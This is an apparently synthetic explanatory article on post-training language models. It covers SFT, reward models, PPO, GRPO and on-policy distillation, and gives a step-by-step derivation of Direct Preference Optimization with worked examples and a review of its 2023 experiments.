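# Direct Preference Optimization and the evidence for training reasoning models in alternating stages

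## The training methods involved and what counts as a stage

Post-training is the work developers do on a language model between its first, broad training on text and its release. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a post-training method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate network to score them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate its own answers and makes those with higher reward more likely. Developers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final answer, usually run several of these methods in sequence, and many report that the sequence works better than a single stage of RL. That claim can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

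### From pre-training to the three-step recipe

In pre-training, a developer trains a neural network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model mostly just continues text. For example, after a question about the capital of France, it may produce the same question about Germany and then Italy instead of an answer (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

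SFT turns such a model into one that answers. The developer collects prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the usual name for the model in training when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest on tokens to which the policy gives low probability. For reasoning models, the answer is a long written derivation followed by a result (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*), and the loss includes every token of both. The loss has no term that marks an answer as bad, so SFT can only make the given text more likely.

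Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge chose one answer, $y_c$, and rejected the other, $y_r$. A reward model is a separate network, generally a copy of the language model with a new output layer, that assigns each answer a single score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the judge prefers $y_c$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if $y_c$ scores 2 points higher. The developer trains the reward model by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the pairs. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between scores.

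RL then trains the policy against those scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the model at the start of RL. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Developers want the penalty because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences, and it may give high scores to answers no judge would like if they are far from the text it was trained on. DPO starts from the same objective and reaches its solution without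 fitting the reward model.

The order of SFT, reward model and RL became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The team used roughly 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL, which used the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm. Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that a developer can repeat the last two stages by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy, fitting a new reward model and running RL again, though in practice most of their comparisons came from the SFT models.

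### Rewards from a program, and GRPO

For mathematics and code, a developer can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known result, or runs the code against test cases, and returns 1 or 0. This is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced it as a last stage after SFT and preference tuning. Lambert puts the three stages at about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 RLVR prompts.

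Much of the RL on reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a value model, a further network of about the policy's size that predicts how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, known as rollouts, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

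$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four answers, one right and three wrong, receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Some implementations, including that of *ThinkPrior* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage, with a clip on how far one update can push any token. Because the algorithm doesn't identify which step in a wrong derivation failed, it also penalizes the correct steps.

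If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The rewards then contribute nothing to the update, though *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on models for operations research, points out that the drift penalty still acts on such a group if the developer uses one.

DeepSeek first used GRPO to apply RL to a model that had already been through SFT. With a learned reward model and 64 samples per question, the team raised the model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. These results don't show how RL would have performed without SFT.

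### Why SFT might make later RL work better

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that at least one sample in a group of $G$ is right is $1-(1-p)^G$. With 16 samples, that chance is about 15% at $p$ = 1% and over 99% at $p$ = 30%. When every sample is wrong, as happens about 85% of the time at $p$ = 1%, the group provides no learning signal. For small $p$ the chance is roughly $G$ times $p$, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes, so doubling a success rate near zero nearly doubles the number of usable groups. A short SFT stage on worked solutions, often called a "cold start", could therefore save many times the compute it uses if it moves a model from 1% to 30%. The benefit disappears as $p$ approaches 1, because a group needs a wrong answer too. With eight samples, *ThinkPrior* puts the chance of a mixed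 group at 0.992 for $p$ = 0.5 and at 0.337 for both 0.05 and 0.95.

There is some evidence that this matters in real runs. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) followed two variants of GRPO over many checkpoints and found that relative performance tended to be lower when the share of problems with no correct rollout was higher (a correlation of −0.86). But a weak model fails more problems whatever the cause, so the correlation alone does not show that empty groups hold learning back.

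Methods other than SFT can also address this problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) samples 16 answers per prompt and replaces any group in which all rewards are equal. This restores the signal but requires more sampling. At $p$ = 1%, a developer would need to sample nearly seven groups on average to find a usable one. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring right answers +1 and wrong ones −1 regardless of the group, so that even an all-wrong group updates the policy. Starting with easier prompts would also help.

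The expression $1-(1-p)^G$ is also used to evaluate models. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ is, both averaged over a set of problems. The two metrics can rank models differently. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@16. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a lower pass@1 but a pass@16 above 99%, and RL can learn from far more of the problems.

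The SFT checkpoint with the best pass@1 may be a poor starting point for RL. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model between 1 and 5.8 passes over the same 5,000 problems, then ran identical GRPO on each version. More SFT raised pass@1 before RL from 0.151 to 0.187 but lowered the best pass@10 reached during RL from 0.806 to 0.481. They attribute this to repeated SFT making the model's samples too alike. In one run of the most heavily tuned version, the success rate fell to 2% by step 200, and at that rate most of GRPO's groups of eight samples contain no correct answer.

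The size of the damage is uncertain because those numbers come from 40 problems with 20 samples each. In the same authors' evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the lightly and heavily tuned versions ended much closer, at 0.597 and 0.553. A larger DeepSeek coding model, which began with success rates of 35% to 41%, showed no reversal. The arithmetic supports some SFT before RL when the base model rarely succeeds, but not the conclusion that more SFT is always better.

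### Rejection sampling and on-policy distillation

Rejection sampling is one of two further methods that transfer ability from one stage or model to another. A developer draws many answers from a model, keeps those that pass a check, and uses them as data for SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) compares rejection sampling with other methods by the weight each gives to a token's log-probability. SFT gives every token in its data a weight of 1. Rejection sampling gives 1 to tokens in correct answers and 0 to the rest. GRPO also gives negative weights, so it is the only one of the three that lowers the probability of wrong answers. Rejection sampling allows a second SFT stage without new human writing, because the model trained with RL produces the examples. The developer can mix these with data on other subjects.

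On-policy distillation needs a teacher, a model whose behavior the developer wants to copy. In ordinary distillation the teacher writes answers and the student learns them by SFT. The weakness is that the student trains only on texts the teacher would write, and once in use it has to continue from its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation has the student write the answer and compares the two models' probabilities at each token:

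$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The name for this form is reverse KL, because the student's distribution comes first and the average runs over the student's own choices. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that minimizing it amounts to RL with a reward at every token, equal to the log of the teacher's probability over the student's. If the student gave its chosen token probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the reward is about −1.6; if the teacher would have given it 0.8, the reward is about +0.5. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the commonest implementations score just the sampled token in this way, while others compare the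 whole vocabulary or its likeliest part. Where RLVR returns one verdict on an answer of several thousand tokens, on-policy distillation returns several thousand. Its limits are that someone must have trained the teacher first, and that the two models generally have to divide text into the same tokens.

### Four comparisons under one claim

A stage is a period of training with one objective and one pool of data, starting from the weights the previous stage produced. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convention. For example, the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* periodically makes the current policy the new reference model and updates the reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% of the old data. This could count as one RL stage or several. The claim that multi-stage training beats single-stage training is therefore ambiguous too, and papers use it for largely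 unrelated comparisons.

The most familiar comparison is between SFT followed by RL and RL applied directly to the base model (RL-only). Raschka writes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that DeepSeek's R1 model clearly demonstrated the advantage of SFT followed by RL. But for models that take images as well as text, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites earlier reports that RL-only did better. Its own controlled comparison finds that RL does better mainly when the starting model is already strong, which fits the arithmetic of empty groups.

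R1 was trained in an alternating pipeline (SFT, RL, SFT, RL), but its lead over an RL-only model doesn't establish that alternating is better than one pass of SFT and RL. The lead could come entirely from the first SFT stage, with the second round adding nothing. To test whether alternation helps, a developer has to take two copies of the model after the first round, give both the same amount of further training, switch only one back to SFT, and compare them.

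Mixed training combines SFT and RL in one stage. Some of the designs that Yu and colleagues survey add the SFT and RL losses with weights that shift during training, and others use SFT on prompts the model fails and RL on prompts it solves. If separate stages outperform a mixed run, that is evidence about how to schedule SFT, but it doesn't show whether SFT is useful, because both runs include it.

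Finally, a developer may split RL itself into stages, by maximum answer length or by subject, with or without SFT between them, and compare the sequence with a single RL run over everything. Lambert mentions GLM-5, whose developers ran RL in three stages before a final distillation. Even the standard example of RL-only training was split this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team doubled the maximum answer length of its RL-only model after 8,200 steps, and accuracy jumped.

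### Four checks

A fair comparison of training schedules first requires equal compute, because extra stages add training by default. Operations measure compute better than steps do, since an RL step has to generate hundreds of answers before learning from them, while an SFT step processes existing text. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) gave their main run 500 RL steps after SFT, while the mixed-policy methods had 500 steps in total, so the main run's advantage could have come from longer training. They therefore also report a version with 50 RL steps, which used fewer operations than the mixed-policy methods and still beat them on mathematics.

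Equal data is harder to arrange, and comparisons of SFT-then-RL with RL-only often lack it. The SFT stage usually uses worked solutions from a stronger model, while the RL-only run uses only the final answers to the same problems. If SFT-then-RL wins, the cause may be the stronger model's solutions rather than the order of stages. Example counts are also a poor measure of how much information each method receives. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that SFT on 2,000 samples matched RL on 20,000, but a full written solution holds far more information than a right-or-wrong verdict.

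A baseline is properly tuned when it gets the same care as the method it is compared with. Limozin and colleagues traced weak SFT scores in several papers to two software bugs, the worse of which silently discarded most of each batch's gradients. Fixing both raised the same SFT run's average score from 48.3 to 54.0, a larger gain than many papers claim for a new method. Poorly chosen learning rates can do as much harm. When the team reran one paper's SFT baseline, it scored 48.3 with the published settings and 53.8 with better ones.

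Finally, conclusions about training stages depend on which abilities are measured and how. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, RL straight from the base model finished at 48.0% on problems like those in training, slightly ahead of the 46.6% for RL after SFT. But on a harder held-out set, scored by how many problems the model could solve in several attempts, the developers judged the SFT stage critical. Taken alone, the two results would support opposite conclusions about the value of SFT before RL. Abilities outside the test can also be lost unnoticed. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* warns that a habit learned in SFT, such as answering in the user's own script, can vanish quickly during RL if no reward covers it, even as reasoning benchmark scores rise.

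## How DPO removes the reward model

InstructGPT's developers first fitted a reward model to preference pairs and then ran RL against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can skip the reward model and train the policy on the pairs with a single classification loss. They kept the same objective but solved for the best policy algebraically, then used the result to rewrite the reward model's loss in terms of the policy.

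### The assumption about judges

Both routes assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The odds are therefore $e$ raised to that difference, so they multiply along a chain of comparisons. If judges prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C by four to one, or 80% of the time.

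Real groups of judges can break this rule. Suppose three judges rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores reproduces that cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work that traces part of the error in score-based preference models to such cycles. A separate reward model trained with the usual loss has the same weakness, so cycles alone are no reason to choose either method over the other.

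### Solving the RL objective by algebra

The derivation can treat each prompt separately, so most formulas below leave out $x$. The KL penalty is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, so the reward and the penalty fit under one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ then folds everything into one logarithm:

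$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. The only obstacle is that those products don't sum to 1. Their sum is the partition function,

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

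and dividing each product by it gives a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big) - \log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward but not on the policy, so changing the policy affects only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers had derived this solution.

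A small case shows how it works. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.36 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.59 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.05 | −1.329 |

The products sum to $Z$ = 3.776, and dividing each by that number gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy nearly doubles the probability of B, the best answer, and cuts the probability of C to about a quarter of its reference value. A keeps more than a third of the probability because moving further from the reference model would increase the penalty. A policy that always answered B would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log(1/0.3)$, about 1.20, for a net value of 0.80. That is worse than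 keeping the reference model unchanged, which has an average reward of 1.1 and no penalty. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.53 and a penalty of 0.21, for a net value of about 1.33.

The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for drift is so small that B gets more than 99.9% of the probability. At $\beta = 10$, the three probabilities are about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, close to their starting values.

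Nobody can fill in such a table for a real language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens, and $Z$ is a sum over all of them. Even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation. The formula therefore describes the best policy but gives no practical way to build it, so developers had relied on RL to approach that policy by trial and error.

### How the partition function cancels

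Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.329, so B's reward is 0.671 + 1.329 = 2 and A's is −0.329 + 1.329 = 1. The first term in each sum, the log-ratio, needs only two probabilities, which language models compute easily. The second, $\log Z$, is intractable, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt, so subtracting one reward from another cancels it. B's log-ratio minus A's is 0.671 − (−0.329) = 1, the true difference in reward.

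The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing more than that difference. Substituting the new expression for reward gives the probability of a judge's choice in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model alone:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right).$$

To turn this into a training method, Rafailov and colleagues ran the argument backwards. The developer doesn't know the judges' reward. But the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, is at every moment the optimal policy for some reward, namely

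$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

This is its implicit reward. The developer can fit it to preference data just as one fits a reward model, by making the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible, on average over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)\right].$$

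Once the implicit reward fits the choices as well as it can, no RL is needed, because the policy is already the optimum for that reward. The same algebra works when judges rank several answers at once, because $Z$ also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Lambert says in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers use this version far less.

### What goes and what stays

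RL with PPO involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) stresses how much computation and memory they require. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it removes sampling from the training loop. PPO has to generate new answers token by token before each update, while DPO uses existing answers, whose probabilities a model can compute in one pass each. DPO also drops the rest of the RL machinery, such as advantage estimates and clipping.

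DPO keeps the preference data and the assumption that Bradley–Terry describes them. It also keeps the reference model, because the implicit reward is a ratio to it. In a sense it still has a reward model, since anyone with both the trained model and the reference model can compute $\hat r_\theta$ for any answer and use it as a score. According to Lambert, people often misunderstand this part of DPO. Later comparisons with separate reward models have found weaknesses in this score on answers unlike the training pairs.

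Dropping the sampling also has disadvantages. Unlike DPO, RL can use prompts for which nobody has collected preferences, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. RL also measures drift on the policy's own fresh answers, while in DPO the penalty acts only through $\beta$ and the answers in the dataset. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert calls the resulting KL distance static because the dataset and $\beta$ determine in advance where training is heading, whereas some RL runs adjust the penalty during training.

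### What one update does

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, for a single pair, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38. These are sums over tokens, so −40 could come from a 40-token answer in which each token had a probability of about 0.37. When training starts, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 50%, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

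Suppose that after some training the policy's values are −38 for the chosen answer and −41 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are now

$$0.1 \times (-38 + 40) = 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times (-41 + 38) = -0.3.$$

The difference is 0.5, so the predicted probability of the judge's choice is $\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.622, and the loss is about 0.474. The reference model's initial preference for the rejected answer added nothing to the loss, because DPO measures only changes from the reference. The chosen answer is now about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely, but because $\beta$ is 0.1, the predicted probability rises only from 50% to 62%.

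The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_r) - \hat r_\theta(y_c)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big].$$

Because training moves against the gradient, the last bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer, as SFT on that answer would, and lowers the probability of the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight equal to one minus the predicted probability of the judge's choice. In the example, the weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.378 later. It would be 0.622 if the policy had moved equally far in the wrong direction. Once the difference in implicit reward reaches 5, the weight is below 0.007 and the pair has almost no further effect.

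The weight matters because log probabilities have no lower bound. A method that raised $\log\pi_\theta(y_c)$ and lowered $\log\pi_\theta(y_r)$ with equal weight could keep lowering the second forever. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method, called unlikelihood training, on summaries of Reddit posts, and the model's output degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

The weight depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it does not control the absolute level of either probability. Policy values of −45 and −48 would give the same loss of 0.474, although both answers would be less likely than under the reference model. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's open-source *DPO Trainer*, DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected answers less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

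### Which rewards a policy can represent

DPO can replace a reward model well only if all preferences can be written in the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. To show that they can, Rafailov and colleagues sort rewards into equivalence classes. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt: $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$. In the three-answer example, rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 11, 12 and 10.

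Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. They also have the same optimal policy. For example, adding 10 to every reward multiplies each product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z$. Recovering any one reward from the right class is therefore enough.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, every class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof uses the same rearrangement as before. Subtracting $\beta\log Z$ from any reward $r$ leaves $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is in the same class as $r$ because $\beta\log Z$ depends only on the prompt. In the example, subtracting 1.329 from 1, 2 and 0 gives the log-ratios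 in the last column of the table. Each class contains only one such reward, because the probabilities of $\pi$ must sum to 1, which fixes the amount subtracted for each prompt.

The paper also uses this constant, $\beta\log Z$, to help explain PPO's instability. Subtracting it from every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but without a baseline like this, the updates computed from sampled answers can vary widely. PPO trains its value model to provide a baseline, which can itself be difficult. GRPO uses its group average for a similar purpose. DPO needs no baseline because the constant cancels within each pair.

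The condition on the reference model is easy to meet, since a language model normally gives every token some probability. The phrase "for some policy" is the weak point because it covers every possible probability distribution over answers, as if the developer could set the probability of each answer to each prompt separately. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, and changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the reward closest to the true one among those the network can represent. How often each pair appears in the data determines which reward counts as closest.

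Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and equal probabilities under the reference model. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. If nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. With $\beta$ at 1, $\theta$ ends up near 1. The probability of the second answer, the best of the three, falls from 33% to about 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. RL against the true reward would lower $\theta$ instead.

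The preference data in this example are unlimited and follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so the failure comes entirely from the policy's limited flexibility. The example proves that DPO can make a model worse than its starting point even on clean data. But a one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and it doesn't show how often this happens to a network with billions of parameters. For such networks, the equivalence between DPO and RL on a reward model is an idealization, and only experiments can show how much is lost.

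### Running DPO

A developer normally starts from a model that has gone through SFT. One copy becomes the policy, and a second, frozen copy becomes the reference model. Hugging Face's software makes the second copy automatically unless the developer supplies a different reference.

Next the developer needs pairs of answers. In the original procedure, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and people choose between them. Human judgments are expensive, so language models now supply many of the preferences. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide based on the company's SmolLM3 model, describes two common approaches. One takes a strong model's answer as the chosen one and a weak model's answer as the rejected one. The SmolLM3 team made more than 250,000 pairs this way, using Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Nobody compares the two answers, so the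 label is wrong whenever the weak model wrote the better one. The other approach samples several answers from the model about to be trained and grades them with a reward model or an automatic checker. A developer who uses a reward model for grading still depends on one, even though DPO doesn't train it.

The pairs should resemble what the reference model would write. If they come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen answers and using the resulting model as the reference. The AI company Thinking Machines likewise recommends a light round of SFT, or collecting preferences on the model's own answers, in its documentation, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*.

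Before training, the developer can run the reference model over the whole dataset once and store its log-probabilities. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory, because the reference model no longer has to be in memory with the policy. For each batch of pairs, the training program then computes the policy's log-probability for both answers in each pair, subtracts the stored reference values, evaluates the loss and updates the policy. The loss takes about four lines of code.

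The usual value of $\beta$ is 0.1. It was the default in the 2023 experiments, apart from summarization, which used 0.5, and both Hugging Face and Thinking Machines suggest it as a starting point. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) contains a formula that shows what the choice implies. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers $y_c$, a perfectly trained policy satisfies

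$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c)}{\pi^*(y_r)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 60% of judges prefer the chosen answer, the factor on the right is 1.5 at $\beta$ = 1, 2.25 at $\beta$ = 0.5 and about 58 at $\beta$ = 0.1. A large $\beta$ can therefore leave the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. In the worked example, the reference model made the rejected answer about 7 times as likely, and a factor of 2.25 would not reverse that. As $\alpha$ approaches 100%, the factor grows without limit for any $\beta$. A dataset with one verdict per pair looks unanimous on every pair, so $\beta$ alone may not keep the policy near the reference model, and how long and how fast the model trains also matter.

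DPO uses low learning rates. Rafailov and colleagues raised the rate gradually to $10^{-6}$ over the first 150 steps, with batches of 64 pairs. Hugging Face's library also defaults to $10^{-6}$ for DPO, a fiftieth of its general default, and Thinking Machines recommends between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. According to Lambert, the field took from the paper's release in May 2023 until about that fall to find data and settings that worked.

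Small steps are enough, probably because log-probabilities add up over the tokens of an answer. For the policy to predict a judge's choice with 90% confidence at $\beta$ = 0.1, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers must differ by about 22. If each answer has 100 tokens, the policy can reach that difference by making each token of the chosen answer about 12% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

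During training, the developer can track how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one, and by how much. The log-probability of the chosen answers is also worth tracking, because it can fall even while the loss is falling.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first was a controlled test in which GPT-2 Large continued the opening words of IMDb film reviews. They knew the true reward because it was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the result was. After SFT on reviews, the model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Comparing the scores within each set of four gave six preference pairs, for 150,000 in all. The team then did 22 training runs across several methods and settings, measuring the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference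 model every 100 steps.

DPO had the highest reward at every level of drift, beating both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores. The second result is more surprising because DPO had less information than that version of PPO. Its training pairs recorded which of two reviews was more positive but not by how much. No policy can beat an exact solution of the objective with the true reward, so this PPO's shortfall must come from how well it optimized, not from errors in a reward model. Although the team tuned one of its two PPO implementations for this test, the experiment shows only that DPO was the better optimizer in this setup, with a small model and short texts. It doesn't establish how DPO compares with the best possible PPO.

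In the summarization test, the models summarized Reddit posts. The preference data were human judgments that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on summaries from a similar model. DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, PPO's results fell as low as those of the base GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model, which suggests that DPO's gain came from comparing chosen summaries with rejected ones.

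Because GPT-4 was the judge, the team checked its judgments against people's. Volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical fields, compared summaries from three models with PPO's at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same matchups with two prompts, one for choosing the better summary and one that also mentioned concision. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won.

| Model compared with PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
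|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

Whether DPO or PPO came out ahead depended on the prompt given to GPT-4. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and the team used the concise prompt for its main results. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). The human result is the best evidence for DPO in this experiment, but it comes from 272 judgments. The margin of error would be about 6 points either way if the judgments were independent, but it is wider because pairs of volunteers judged the same summaries.

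The team also tested the two Reddit-trained models on news articles without further training. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. PPO had also trained on Reddit posts without preference labels, which DPO could not use, but this extra data gave it no visible advantage on the news articles.

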